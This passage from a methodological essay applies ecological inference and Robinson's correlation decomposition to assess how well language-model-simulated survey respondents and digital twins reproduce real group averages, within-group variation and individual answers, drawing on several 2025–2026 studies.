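Kuriwaki and McCartan's reassessment, first posted in January 2026, treats p and q as missing data. They compare the problem to estimating the effect of a treatment, where a researcher sees each patient's outcome with or without the treatment but never both. Researchers there often assume that treated and untreated patients are comparable once they have allowed for recorded characteristics. The equivalent for group data is a condition called coarsening at random:

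E[p, q | Z, X, N] = E[p, q | Z]

Z is the set of recorded characteristics of the area, such as income or population density, and N is its population. The condition requires that, among areas with the same Z, knowing an area's composition or size does not change its expected rates. If Z contains no characteristics, the condition reduces to the weaker form of constancy.

If it holds, the analyst can proceed in three steps:

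1. Fit a regression of Y on X in which the height and slope of the line may vary with Z.
2. Use it to predict Y for each area as if everyone there were Black, keeping Z as it is.
3. Average the predictions, weighting each area by its actual number of Black residents.

Kuriwaki and McCartan tested this method and older ones on data where the individual answers are known. North Carolina's public voter file records the race and party registration of about 5.1 million people in 2,465 precincts. They reduced the file to precinct percentages and tried to recover the share of each racial group registered as Democrats.

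| Group | True share | Goodman | King | Regression with area characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.5% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 17.6% |
| Black | 73.8% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Hispanic | 33.2% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 28.7% |

All three methods exaggerate the difference between Black and white voters. The true gap is 54 points, and King's model estimates it at 72. Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the fitted line. In *Bias in Ecological Regression*, Ansolabehere and Rivers had derived the direction of this error from their formulas and predicted that it would be larger for the minority than for the majority.

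The Hispanic estimates are worse for another reason, which is that no precinct was more than 27 per cent Hispanic. Predicting the result in an all-Hispanic precinct therefore means extending the line far beyond the data. Of Goodman's and King's methods, one gives an estimate that is too high and the other one that is too low, and King's estimate of 85.9 per cent has a standard error of only about one percentage point. Adding education, income, age, density and distance from a city or university brings the estimate for Hispanic voters close to the truth but barely improves the one for Black voters.

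The second test used anonymous ballot records from 2020 in 63 congressional districts. About 5 per cent of voters who backed a major-party presidential candidate chose the other party for the House of Representatives. Most of the methods' estimates were too low. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16 per cent of Biden voters supported the Republican incumbent, Michael Gallagher, but the regression line gave an estimate of 9 per cent. It also implied that 102 per cent of Trump voters had supported Gallagher. The line depends most on lopsided precincts, where voters split their votes least.

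Controlling for recorded characteristics is a limited remedy. Comparing only counties where a similar share of people had been enslaved in 1860 could make the condition plausible for the Wallace vote, but that share predicts the Black population of 1968 so closely that little variation would remain for estimation. In the ballot data, voters' behaviour changed with the composition of the precinct itself, which no control variable can separate out.

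An analyst also cannot confirm the condition from the group data. Kuriwaki and McCartan recommend calculating how strongly an unrecorded characteristic would have to be related to both composition and outcome to overturn a result. For North Carolina, they could not think of a characteristic with strong enough relationships to eliminate the racial difference in registration, even though they overestimated that difference by about 10 points. A conclusion about the direction of a difference can therefore be safer than one about its size, provided the analyst knows enough about the place to judge which characteristics are missing.

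The margins fix a range of possible individual relationships, and choosing one from that range requires other information. This may come from a survey of individuals (as it did for the Wallace vote), from knowledge of how people sorted themselves into areas, or from an assumption that may be wrong. A language model that produces individual answers also fills in the missing cells, using whatever information its training and the prompt provide.

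## What too little variation within groups does to the inference

If the simulated people in each group are too alike, correlations calculated from their answers will be wrong. An analyst can use an equation in Robinson's 1950 article to work out the size of the error for a hypothetical simulator before testing any real model.

### Splitting the individual correlation

Robinson wrote his equation with the ecological correlation on the left. Huang gives an equivalent form for the individual correlation:

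r = ηX ηY r_e + √(1 − ηX²) √(1 − ηY²) r_w

- r is the individual correlation between X and Y across the whole population.
- r_e is the ecological correlation, weighted by group size.
- r_w is the within-group correlation, among members of the same group.
- ηX and ηY are the correlation ratios, so ηX² is the share of X's variance that lies between groups.

The equation follows from the rule that the total covariance is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. Each covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the group averages of X is ηX times the overall standard deviation of X, and the standard deviation of people's distances from those averages is √(1 − ηX²) times the overall one. Substituting these into the two parts and dividing by the overall standard deviations gives the equation.

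The two terms can be very unequal. Across the five census areas used earlier to test Goodman's regression, ηX² is 0.062 for race, ηY² is 0.007 for illiteracy, r_e is 0.92 and r_w is 0.19, so

r = 0.021 × 0.92 + 0.965 × 0.19 ≈ 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20

About nine-tenths of the national correlation came from differences among people living in the same area.

The equation holds exactly only when r_w is the pooled correlation that Huang uses. Huang averages the within-area covariances and variances, then calculates one correlation from them. Robinson described r_w slightly wrongly, as the population-weighted average of the areas' separate correlations. In the census figures, that average is 0.13, and using it would give a national correlation of 0.14 instead of 0.20.

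The equation holds for any way of grouping people, but it does not identify causes. Group averages alone are not enough to calculate r, because r_w is unknown. If 5 per cent of the variance of both variables lies between groups and r_e is 0.8, the individual correlation could be anywhere from −0.91 to 0.99.

### Shrinking the variation within groups

Suppose these are the figures for real people, and their within-group correlation is 0.1. Their correlation across individuals is then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135.

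Suppose a simulator reproduces every group average and the within-group correlation of 0.1, but places each person too close to their group's average on both questions. If the within-group variance falls to a tenth, from 0.95 to 0.095, the total variance falls to 0.145. The share of variance between groups then rises to 0.05/0.145, or 34 per cent, and the individual correlation rises to 0.34.

| Within-group variance that remains | Share of variance between groups | Individual correlation |
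|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 0.135 |
| Half | 10% | 0.17 |
| A quarter | 17% | 0.22 |
| A tenth | 34% | 0.34 |
| None | 100% | 0.80 |

With these numbers, a moderate loss of variation does limited harm, but it can do much more harm when the relationship between groups and the relationship within them have opposite signs. For the six invented people from the suburb and the city centre, the individual correlation between driving and support for the bus lane was −0.13. Halving the within-group variance of both variables changes it to +0.19.

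When no variation remains within groups, an analyst who repeated Robinson's comparison inside the simulated file would get 0.8 from both the groups and the individual records, and would find nothing wrong. Inferring the individual relationship from the group averages is correct for the simulated population. The fallacy is in extending that inference to real people, and the analyst can detect it only with records of real people.

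Rescaling the simulated answers by multiplying each one's distance from the overall average by a constant can restore the human variance, but the correlation stays at 0.8.

### Variation of the wrong kind

A simulator can also get the relationship wrong even with the right amount of variation within groups. The simulations below all match the human group averages, so they also match the ecological correlation of 0.8.

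| | Variance ratio | Within-group correlation | Individual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | 0.1 | 0.135 |
| Simulation with no variation within groups | 0.05 | undefined | 0.80 |
| Simulation with random noise within groups | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Simulation driven too strongly by the persona | 1 | 0.5 | 0.515 |

A simulator that adds random noise scatters each answer around the group average independently of the person's other answers. The within-group correlation is then zero, and only the between-group term of 0.04 remains. Missing variation causes an error in the opposite direction.

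Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, give an example with real survey data. They built a sampler that used no language model and drew each answer independently from the distribution of answers in the person's political party. Correlations between opinions on unrelated issues were about half as strong in its output as among people.

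Missing variation raises a correlation and noise lowers it, so the two errors can cancel. In the invented example, a simulator with about a quarter of the human within-group variance, all of it noise, has an individual correlation of exactly 0.135, but its within-group correlation is still 0 instead of 0.1. Asking the same persona twice helps detect this, because real people mostly repeat their answers, while noise makes the answers vary. Bang and colleagues found that common remedies for correlations that are too high, such as making the model's output more random, worked mainly by adding noise. With one model, these remedies reduced the consistency of repeated answers to between 33 and 59 per cent of the human level.

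The last row of the table describes a simulator that relies too heavily on an attribute in the persona. Suppose the groups are regions, and two opinions are correlated within a region only because of party. If party accounts for a share s of the within-region variance of each opinion and pushes both in the same direction, the within-region correlation equals s. Among real people, s is 0.1. If s is 0.5 in the simulation, the individual correlation rises to 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.515, even though the variance and all the regional averages are right. In three American surveys, Bang and colleagues found that opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated respondents as among people.

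### A ceiling on individual accuracy

Variation within groups also limits how well simulated answers can match particular people. If each group consists of everyone who fits one persona profile, then R², the share of the variance in human answers that lies between profiles, is the squared correlation ratio.

Consider a simulator that always returns the exact conditional mean. Call this mean m and the person's real answer Y. A person's distance from the mean of their profile is uncorrelated with m, so the covariance of Y and m is just the variance of m, or R² × Var(Y). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

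corr(Y, m) = R² Var(Y) / (√Var(Y) × √(R² Var(Y))) = √R²

No rule that uses only the profile can do better, because it cannot distinguish between two people who share one.

A simulator could instead return the answer of another real person, drawn at random from those with the same profile. Two such people share only their profile, so the covariance is again R² × Var(Y). But the drawn answers vary as much as human answers do, so both standard deviations are now √Var(Y), and the correlation is only R².

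| Share of variance the profile explains (R²) | Correlation for the conditional mean (√R²) | Correlation for a perfect random draw (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.63 | 0.40 |

A low individual correlation therefore does not prove that a simulator is bad. If the profile explains 10 per cent of the variance, a simulator that reproduces the full distribution of answers in every profile gives answers that correlate at only 0.10 with those of the people it was matched to. A simulator with a correlation of 0.3 would predict those people's answers better, but its own answers would not be faithful random draws from those distributions.

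Applying the benchmarks requires an estimate of R² from human data. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), persona attributes explained an average of 19.2 per cent of the variance in Europeans' answers, so the benchmarks are about 0.44 and 0.19. The two language models in the study fell between them, at 0.28 and 0.26. If the regression misses part of what the profile could predict, both benchmarks will be too low.

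The benchmarks apply to correlations calculated across people, separately for each question. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) contrasts its modest correlations of this kind with the much higher ones in another study, which calculated them across questions, separately for each person. The second method can produce high correlations even when the simulator has no information about individuals. If the average answers to three questions are 8, 5 and 2, the answers of a simulator that returns 8, 5 and 2 for everyone will correlate well with most people's answers.

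### Accuracy against realistic spread

For the six invented people, a random draw had twice the expected squared error of the conditional mean. The same doubling holds in general, as *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) notes. *PRISM* (2026), which concerns a class of generative models, gives a formula for the cases in between:

expected squared error = P + V₀

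In a survey, P is the variance of real answers within a profile and V₀ is the variance of the simulated ones. If every simulated answer is the conditional mean, V₀ is 0 and the mean squared error is P. Each unit of realistic variance added to the simulated answers adds one unit of error, so a perfect random draw, which has V₀ = P, has an error of 2P.

The conflict is not limited to squared error. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, studied algorithms that reconstruct an image from a degraded copy. They proved that, for any measure of error, the best achievable realism cannot improve as the permitted error shrinks, and that an algorithm close to the limit can improve realism only by increasing error, or reduce error only by losing realism. The same mathematics applies to surveys if the persona replaces the degraded copy and the person's answer replaces the original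 image.

Blau and Michaeli also point out that matching the overall distribution need not double the squared error. Suppose R² is 0.2, and a simulator multiplies each conditional mean's distance from the overall average by 1/√0.2, or about 2.2. The variance ratio becomes 1, and the correlation with individuals remains 0.45 because stretching does not change a correlation. The squared error is 1.11 times the human variance, compared with 0.8 for the unstretched means and 1.6 for a random draw. But simulated people with the same profile still give the same answer, and the profiles differ from one another more than twice as much as they should. This does not show up in the overall variance ratio, so a researcher has to check the variation within profiles separately.

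### What conditional means preserve

Some relationships survive even when everyone with the same profile gives the same answer. Suppose X is an attribute recorded in the persona, such as age, and the simulator returns the exact conditional mean m. Everyone with the same profile has the same age, so there is no covariance between age and the answer within profiles to lose:

Cov(X, m) = Cov(X, Y)

The difference in average answers between old and young respondents is therefore correct, and so is the slope of a regression of the answer on age. But the correlation with age is too large by a factor of 1/√R², because the simulated answers vary too little. If R² is 0.2, a true correlation of 0.2 would become 0.45.

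This protection does not extend to the relationship between two simulated answers, since people with the same profile can differ on both. It also does not cover attributes the researcher left out of the persona, and it requires the conditional means to be correct.

### Shares above and below a threshold

Many uses of surveys depend on how many people fall on each side of a line, such as the share who oppose a plan. Suppose real answers on a scale from 0 to 10 average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, while simulated answers have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5. Both sets of answers roughly follow a bell curve.

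| | Real people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 42% | 16% |
| Above 9 | 8% | almost 0% |
| Below 5 if the average rises to 6 | 34% | 2% |

In the simulation, a population divided 58 to 42 appears to have a large majority, even though the average is exactly right. The simulation also gets the effect of a change wrong. Raising the average by half a point moves 8 per cent of real people above 5, but 14 per cent of simulated ones. If the average started at 7, 21 per cent of real people would still be below 5, but the simulation would have almost nobody there and would show no one crossing. These errors matter especially in models of crowds, where people join a movement once enough others have.

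Ordinary statistical predictions have the same weakness. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trained an elastic net, a form of linear regression, on people's answers to questions about AI, then used it to predict the answers of people not included in the training. For three attitude scores, its predictions correlated 0.48, 0.46 and 0.52 with the real scores. The ratios of predicted to real standard deviations were almost identical, at 0.48, 0.47 and 0.52, which follows algebraically when predictions are conditional means. The predicted averages were correct to three decimal places, but the predicted distributions were less accurate. Across the five percentiles compared, the largest error for each score was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

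Language models can also get the average wrong. In the survey that Suchecki and Florès used, 55 per cent of people had little or no interest in politics, compared with 5 and 8 per cent of the respondents that the two models simulated. The simulated answers varied too little and, on average, showed too much interest in politics.

### Standard errors and shared bias

The usual standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents, it is 0.079 for real people whose answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, and 0.016 for simulated people whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. The simulated survey appears as precise as a survey of 25,000 real people, but only because its respondents are too alike.

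Correlations can look too precise for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 simulated people belong to nine equally large groups, everyone in a group gives the same answers, and the correlation is 0.8. Standard software treats the 1,000 people as independent observations and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.82. But the data contain only nine distinct pairs of values. Treating these as nine observations gives an interval from 0.29 to 0.96, and even that interval is only for the correlation between groups.

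The formula for the standard error also assumes that respondents' errors are independent and tend to cancel. Simulated respondents produced by the same model share its mistakes. If the model's answers are too high by b on average, and their standard deviation is s, the expected squared error of an average over n simulated respondents is

b² + s²/n

Adding respondents reduces only the second term. This is why, in Hou and Wang's example, the confidence interval contained the true figure less often as the simulated sample grew. With a bias of half a point, the average of even an unlimited number of simulated respondents would be only as accurate as the average of 25 randomly sampled real people whose answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, since 2.5²/25 = 0.5².

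An average that is off by b human standard deviations is as accurate as a random survey of 1/b² people. Suchecki and Florès simulated 14,000 respondents, and across 15 questions their two models' averages were off by a mean of 0.44 and 0.50 standard deviations, which corresponds to a random survey of only four or five people. Averaging over several models removes only the errors they do not share, and these two erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions.

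More training data may not remove the bias either. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) derives a fixed offset between a model's estimate and the true conditional mean, which remains no matter how much training data the model receives.

A researcher can correct the bias by surveying real respondents and simulating each of them. The average difference between their real and simulated answers estimates b, which the researcher subtracts from the average of a much larger simulated sample. The precision of the result depends on how well the simulated answers predict each individual's real answers. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the variance is lower than that of an estimate from the real respondents alone by at most a fraction ρ², no matter how many simulated answers are added.

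*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) applies this limit to digital twins, which are simulated respondents built from many recorded answers of one real person. In the experimental task where the twins tracked individuals best, the correlation was 0.26. The twins could therefore reduce variance by at most 6.7 per cent, so 1,000 people and an unlimited supply of twins would give about the same precision as 1,072 people alone.

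## Comparisons with population surveys: group averages against individual answers

When researchers build personas from survey respondents, they can measure a simulation's accuracy for both group averages and individuals. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, measured both for 30 countries, using the same respondents, questions and prompts throughout. Most earlier evaluations covered only the United States. In one of them, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo how its personas felt about various social and political groups.

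The human answers came from Round 11 of the European Social Survey. Wang drew 685 respondents at random from each country, the number available in the smallest national sample, and used 42 questions on subjects such as trust in institutions, immigration, health, religion and life satisfaction. Each persona was an English paragraph stating 20 recorded attributes, including country, age, education, income and left-right position. Two small downloadable models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered each question with a single number. Wang prompted them either to answer as the person or to predict the person's answer. The four combinations of model and prompt produced about 3.5 million attempted answers. Unless otherwise stated, the results below are for Wang's reference condition, Qwen answering as the person.

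The personas left out anything that the questions asked about. An earlier version had included seven such attributes, among them the number of people with whom the respondent could discuss personal matters. Simulated and real answers to the question about that number correlated at 0.85 across individuals when the prompt included it, but at only 0.04 when it did not. A high correlation across individuals may therefore mean only that the model copied the answer from the persona.

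Wang calculated two correlations for each question. The between-country correlation compares the 30 simulated national averages with the 30 real ones. The within-country correlation compares the simulated answers of 685 personas in one country with the real answers of the 685 people they describe. If X is the simulated answer and Y the real one, these are the ecological and within-group correlations in Robinson's equation, so accuracy at one level does little to limit accuracy at the other.

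### What the country name contributes

Most of the agreement between simulated and real national averages came from one sentence of the persona.

| Attributes in the persona | Median between-country correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| All 20 attributes | 0.44 |

Adding the political or socioeconomic attributes to the short persona made the ranking of countries worse. Adding household income lowered accuracy even on the questions about income. The model's answers changed with these details, but not in the way real people's answers do. In the terms of Firebaugh's rule, the simulated answers depend almost entirely on the group and very little on the person's own attributes, so we can infer almost nothing about individuals from a relationship across countries.

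The national samples also differ in age, education and other attributes, and these differences could have produced some of the agreement even without the country name. To test this, Wang gave every persona the wrong country and left the rest of the paragraph unchanged. The table shows the median correlation with the respondents' real countries for the 29 questions on which a higher number means more of what is being measured.

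| Country named in the persona | Median between-country correlation |
|---|---|
| The right one | 0.56 |
| None | 0.40 |
| A wrong one | 0.34 |

The drop from no name to a wrong name suggests that the model used the country name, but the margin of error for that drop only just excludes zero, so the gain from the right name is stronger evidence. The wrong name also did not make the personas plausible residents of the country it named, since their averages matched that country about as poorly as they matched the real one.

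The other attributes still contained some information about the respondent's real country. When the paragraph didn't name the country, a classifier that Wang trained on the personas identified it in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent by guessing. The categories for education, marital status and main activity were the most informative. The figure of 0.40 therefore doesn't measure how well a model does with no information about the country.

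These experiments show that the country name changes the averages, but not why. The model may have learned earlier survey results, or it may be reproducing what people commonly say about a country. Both would produce similar averages where common opinion is right. Wang cites Terracciano and colleagues (2005), who found that people agreed with one another about the character of nations, but that their ratings did not match the personality traits measured among residents.

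Wang leans towards the second explanation because the model did best on subjects where the ranking of countries is well known. The between-country correlations for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system were all near 0.80. The model did badly on income, health and safety after dark, subjects on which a country has less of a public reputation. But there is another reason for these poor results, unrelated to reputation.

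### Why the model ranked some countries backwards

The between-country correlation was negative for 11 of the 42 questions. It was lowest, at −0.82, for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. A model with no information about the countries would produce a correlation near zero, so −0.82 suggests that this model had information about their order but reversed it.

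The survey's interviewers show people a card with the answer options in words. For 39 of the questions, Wang's prompts gave only a range of numbers, such as "1-5". On 13 questions the numbers run in the opposite direction to what the wording suggests, with 1 standing for strong agreement and 5 for strong disagreement. Ten of the 11 questions with reversed rankings were among these 13, and the direction of the scale accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in the between-country correlations.

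Wang tested this explanation in a second experiment on 22 questions, running the personas with and without the country name, and with and without words for the two ends of the scale. When the prompt gave only numbers, adding the country name improved the ranking on questions with an ordinary scale and worsened it on questions with a reversed one. When the prompt described the ends in words, adding the country name improved the ranking on every ordinary-scale question and on eight of the ten reversed ones in the main comparison. The pattern was the same for Llama. For Qwen with the full persona, the median correlation on the 22 questions was 0.32 with numbers alone and 0.65 with the ends described in words.

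The discarded personas support this account. Some of them stated how healthy the respondent was, yet the simulated answers to the health question still correlated at −0.33 with the real ones. The model apparently reversed the numerical scale for the answers.

Tests of simulated respondents therefore partly measure how the researcher presented the answer scale. Two studies using the same model and questions could reach opposite conclusions about a country's rank because only one printed the words "agree strongly". The result also weakens Wang's suggestion about public reputation, since the questions on income, health and safety all had reversed scales.

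### Levels, spread and a simple alternative

Even if the correlation were 1, every simulated average could be two points too high, or the differences between countries could be a tenth of their real size. Averaged over the questions, the simulated answers were in fact too high in all 30 countries, by between 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. The simulated averages also varied too little between countries. For the median question, their standard deviation was 0.28 times the real one.

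Simulated people within a country were also too similar. Their standard deviation was between 0.57 and 0.61 times the human one, depending on how Wang averaged the ratios, so their variance was about a third of the human variance. Qwen therefore differs from the hypothetical simulator discussed earlier, which reproduces every group average and loses only the variation inside groups. Qwen lost variation at both levels and lost a larger fraction of it between countries, so the share of variance between countries was too small rather than too large.

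Lin's concordance coefficient multiplies the correlation by a penalty for errors in level and spread, so it reaches 1 only if the simulated averages equal the real ones. Its median was 0.036, compared with 0.44 for the correlation alone.

Wang also estimated each country's averages without a language model, by taking the mean of the other countries in its region. Each error in this table is the average distance from the real national figures, with every question rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

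| Method | Median between-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, full persona | 0.44 | 0.180 |
| Average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Region and national income per head | 0.62 | 0.052 |

The average of the neighbours was closer than the model's estimate to the real level on 41 of the 42 questions. Correcting the model's level would not have made it more accurate than the neighbours' average. Wang calculates that removing a constant error from each question would cut the model's median error by about 64 per cent, to roughly 0.064. A researcher can make that correction only with human answers to the same question.

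The results for rankings are closer. The persona with only a country name reached 0.52, against 0.55 for the neighbours, and that gap is smaller than the typical difference on one question between two identical runs of the model. Naming the endpoints might have put the model ahead, but the figure of 0.65 comes from a different set of questions, for which Wang does not report the neighbours' result. The neighbours' answers are available only if someone has already asked the question in nearby countries. Where nobody has, a rough ranking from a language model could still be of some use. Wang reports that Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in accuracy on life satisfaction, where ordinary regressions outperformed four language models across 64 countries.

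### How pooling questions hides a reversed ranking

Wang reports one much higher correlation between simulated and real averages, 0.82, as a warning. It comes from pooling all 1,260 combinations of country and question. When each question is taken separately, the median correlation is only 0.44, and the correlation is negative for 11 questions.

This happens because the questions use different scales. An average on a scale from 0 to 10 is usually higher than one on a scale from 1 to 4, in both the simulation and the survey. Two invented questions in three countries are enough to reproduce the effect.

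| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (0–10), real average | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Question 1 (0–10), simulated average | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Question 2 (1–4), real average | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Question 2 (1–4), simulated average | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

The simulation gets the order of the countries exactly backwards on both questions, so the correlation for each is −1. Pooling the six pairs of averages gives a correlation of +0.76. Robinson's equation shows where it comes from if the questions take the place of his areas. About 88 per cent of the variance lies between the questions, where the correlation is +1, and 12 per cent lies within them, where it is −1:

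r = 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76

The pooled correlation mostly reflects which questions have high averages, and a model can predict that from the length of each question's response scale. Citing the correlation as evidence that a model can compare countries is therefore an aggregation error of the kind Robinson described.

Correlations calculated for one country across all questions have the same defect. They ranged from 0.69 in Bulgaria to 0.91 in Finland, and each country's correlation included the questions on which Qwen reversed the order. A researcher who wants to compare countries has to check the correlation across countries separately for each question.

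### Accuracy for individuals

Within countries, the highest median correlation between simulated and real answers for either model and either prompt was 0.028, from Qwen. A linear regression predicting the real answers from age, gender, years of education, income and left-right position reached a median of 0.21. Wang concludes that the models' accuracy for individuals is negligible.

That conclusion is right for anyone who wants to predict particular people, but the gap between 0.028 and 0.21 exaggerates how badly the model represents the population. The regression had access to the real answers and predicts conditional means, whereas Qwen's answers are partly random. A model that drew answers at random from the correct conditional distributions would score only 0.21², or about 0.04. Qwen falls short of that too, but by much less.

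Wang's measurement of randomness needs the same caution. In a repeated run, 95 per cent of the variance in Qwen's answers within countries was random variation between runs, which Wang takes as a sign that the answers contain almost nothing specific to the respondent. But the five attributes in the regression explain only about 4 per cent of the variance among real people in the same country, so if a simulator drew its answers from the true distribution for each combination of those attributes, about 96 per cent of their variance would also be random.

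The remaining 5 per cent is more informative, because it reflects how the model's answers vary with the persona. Averaging each persona's answers over many runs would remove the randomness and raise the correlation from 0.028 to roughly 0.028/√0.05, or 0.13. This figure is rough because the random share comes from a repeated run and will differ between questions. It is still well below the 0.21 that a simple regression achieves with five attributes, and a regression using all 20 would set a higher standard. The model therefore extracts some information about individuals from the persona, but less than the five-attribute regression does.

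Misread scales account for part of this shortfall. The five attributes predict how people feel about their household income better than they predict any other answer, with a correlation of 0.47, but Qwen's mean correlation on that question was −0.15. Naming the scale's endpoints in the prompt raised the median within-country correlation on the 22 test questions from 0.010 to 0.079. No other change to the prompt improved it. Even with the endpoints named, the model's answers varied less than human answers did.

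Wang found no support for using the national averages, which are easier to check, to choose countries where the individual records are trustworthy. Across the 30 countries, accuracy on the averages and on individuals correlated at −0.21, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.49 to 0.10. Switzerland scored 0.91 on the averages and 0.014 on individuals, while Israel scored 0.75 and 0.077. Because the individual scores are close to zero everywhere, the order of the countries matters less than the absence of any clear positive relationship.

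Accuracy on averages was a better guide to which *questions* had accurate individual answers. Across the 42 questions, the two kinds of accuracy correlated at 0.85. Much of that correlation came from reversed scales, which lowered both kinds of accuracy, and among the questions with ordinary scales it was 0.49. But a question that does relatively well on both can still have a within-country correlation near 0.1.

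### Differences between groups in American surveys

The groups that matter most in a national survey are usually demographic or political, and evidence on the direction of the error for these groups is mixed. Aaron Smith and five co-authors at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built digital twins of members of Pew's survey panel. They gave a language model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, and had it complete new questionnaires as that person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, their report of 30 September 2026, concludes that the twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A separate chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, finds that the twins tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost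 universal.

*Necessary for What?*, an audit by Wang, Shan and Ku published in November 2026, found errors in the other direction, with models making groups look more alike than they are. It tested how much a model gains from a respondent's demographic record when it already has eight of that person's earlier answers. The audit used 1,000 members of the Pew panel, with 63 questions on economic inequality, and 1,513 Americans from an international survey, with 27 questions on national identity and citizenship. Eleven downloadable models answered both surveys, and three commercial ones answered the Pew questions. The models preserved group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were largest for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

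The form of the answer could explain some of the disagreement between the audit and Pew's report. The audit averaged the probabilities that a model assigned to each option, which can preserve a difference between 60 per cent support in one group and 45 per cent in another. A model that always returns the most likely answer turns those figures into 100 and 0 per cent, which produces both distortions that Pew found. Differences in the questions and models may also have contributed, and only a test that varied one of these factors at a time could separate their effects.

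One experiment in the audit tested whether simulated group differences come from respondents' earlier answers or from the demographic labels in the prompt. The researchers shuffled the demographic records, so that the model received one person's earlier answers with a stranger's age, religion, ethnicity and other attributes. They then sorted the simulated answers in two ways, by the respondent's real group and by the group named in the prompt. Given a religious woman's earlier answers and a non-religious man's record, the model would respond like a religious person if it relied on the answers and like a non-religious person if it relied on the record. More group differences appeared when the researchers sorted by the group named in the prompt.

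This undermines the common practice of validating simulated surveys by checking that they reproduce known differences between groups. A model can pass that check by giving the stereotypical answer for each label, without using any other information about the respondent. The same audit found that the record added little to the prediction of individual answers. For the downloadable models, most of the improvement in population estimates remained when a census record or an invented persona replaced the respondent's own record. Comparisons between groups improved only with the respondent's own record. This is expected if the model follows the label, because a random label puts the stereotypical answer in the wrong group.

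In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models compressed the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, which suggests that no single direction of error is typical. They rarely identified which groups differed most, and sometimes two models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

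Ratto also found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the average of the whole survey. This is a severe result, but the benchmark combines errors in the overall level of support with errors in the differences between groups. If support is 40 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in another, the overall average of 50 is wrong by 10 points for each. A model that returned 55 and 75 would be wrong by 15 points for each, even though it got the difference exactly right. The models' failure to identify which groups differ most is therefore stronger evidence that they compare groups poorly, because an equal error in every group would not cause it.

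### Flattened groups and unpredictable bias

Group averages can also conceal whose view of the group the model is giving. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (A. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) identifies two separate problems. As Wang summarises the work, prompting a model with an identity reduces the variety of answers within the group, and the answers can resemble what outsiders say about the group instead of what its members say about themselves. Restoring the variety would not solve the second problem, because the answers would then vary around an outsider's idea of the group.

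In *Machine bias*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) compared simulated answers with survey answers to four World Values Survey questions in five countries. The models returned nearly the same distribution of answers whichever social group the prompt described. Their answers to each question varied little, and the bias changed unpredictably from one question to the next. A researcher can subtract a bias that stays the same across questions, but when its direction changes, a correction learned on one question may increase the error on another.

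### Whether the results apply to larger models

Wang's exact figures come from two models with seven and eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far smaller than the strongest models available in 2026. The result for reversed scales may be the least likely to hold for stronger models, because they might have learned how answers to well-known survey questions are coded. Wang did not test this, and researchers can avoid the problem with any model by stating in words what each end of the scale means.

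There is better evidence that the errors in group differences occur across models. Ratto found them in three leading models. The disclosure audit covered downloadable models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters and commercial models including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. Wang and colleagues report that the flattened and reversed differences in attitudes persist in larger models.

Verasight has published several comparisons with similar results, though it sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer. *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared simulated answers with a survey of 1,500 American adults. Switching to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and adding information about voter turnout and attitudes did not reliably improve accuracy. The simulation came close on the most commonly asked poll questions but failed on most new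 ones and on subgroups. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, by Morris and Leff, put questions submitted by other researchers to 2,000 adults and a matching simulated sample. The simulation failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political subjects.

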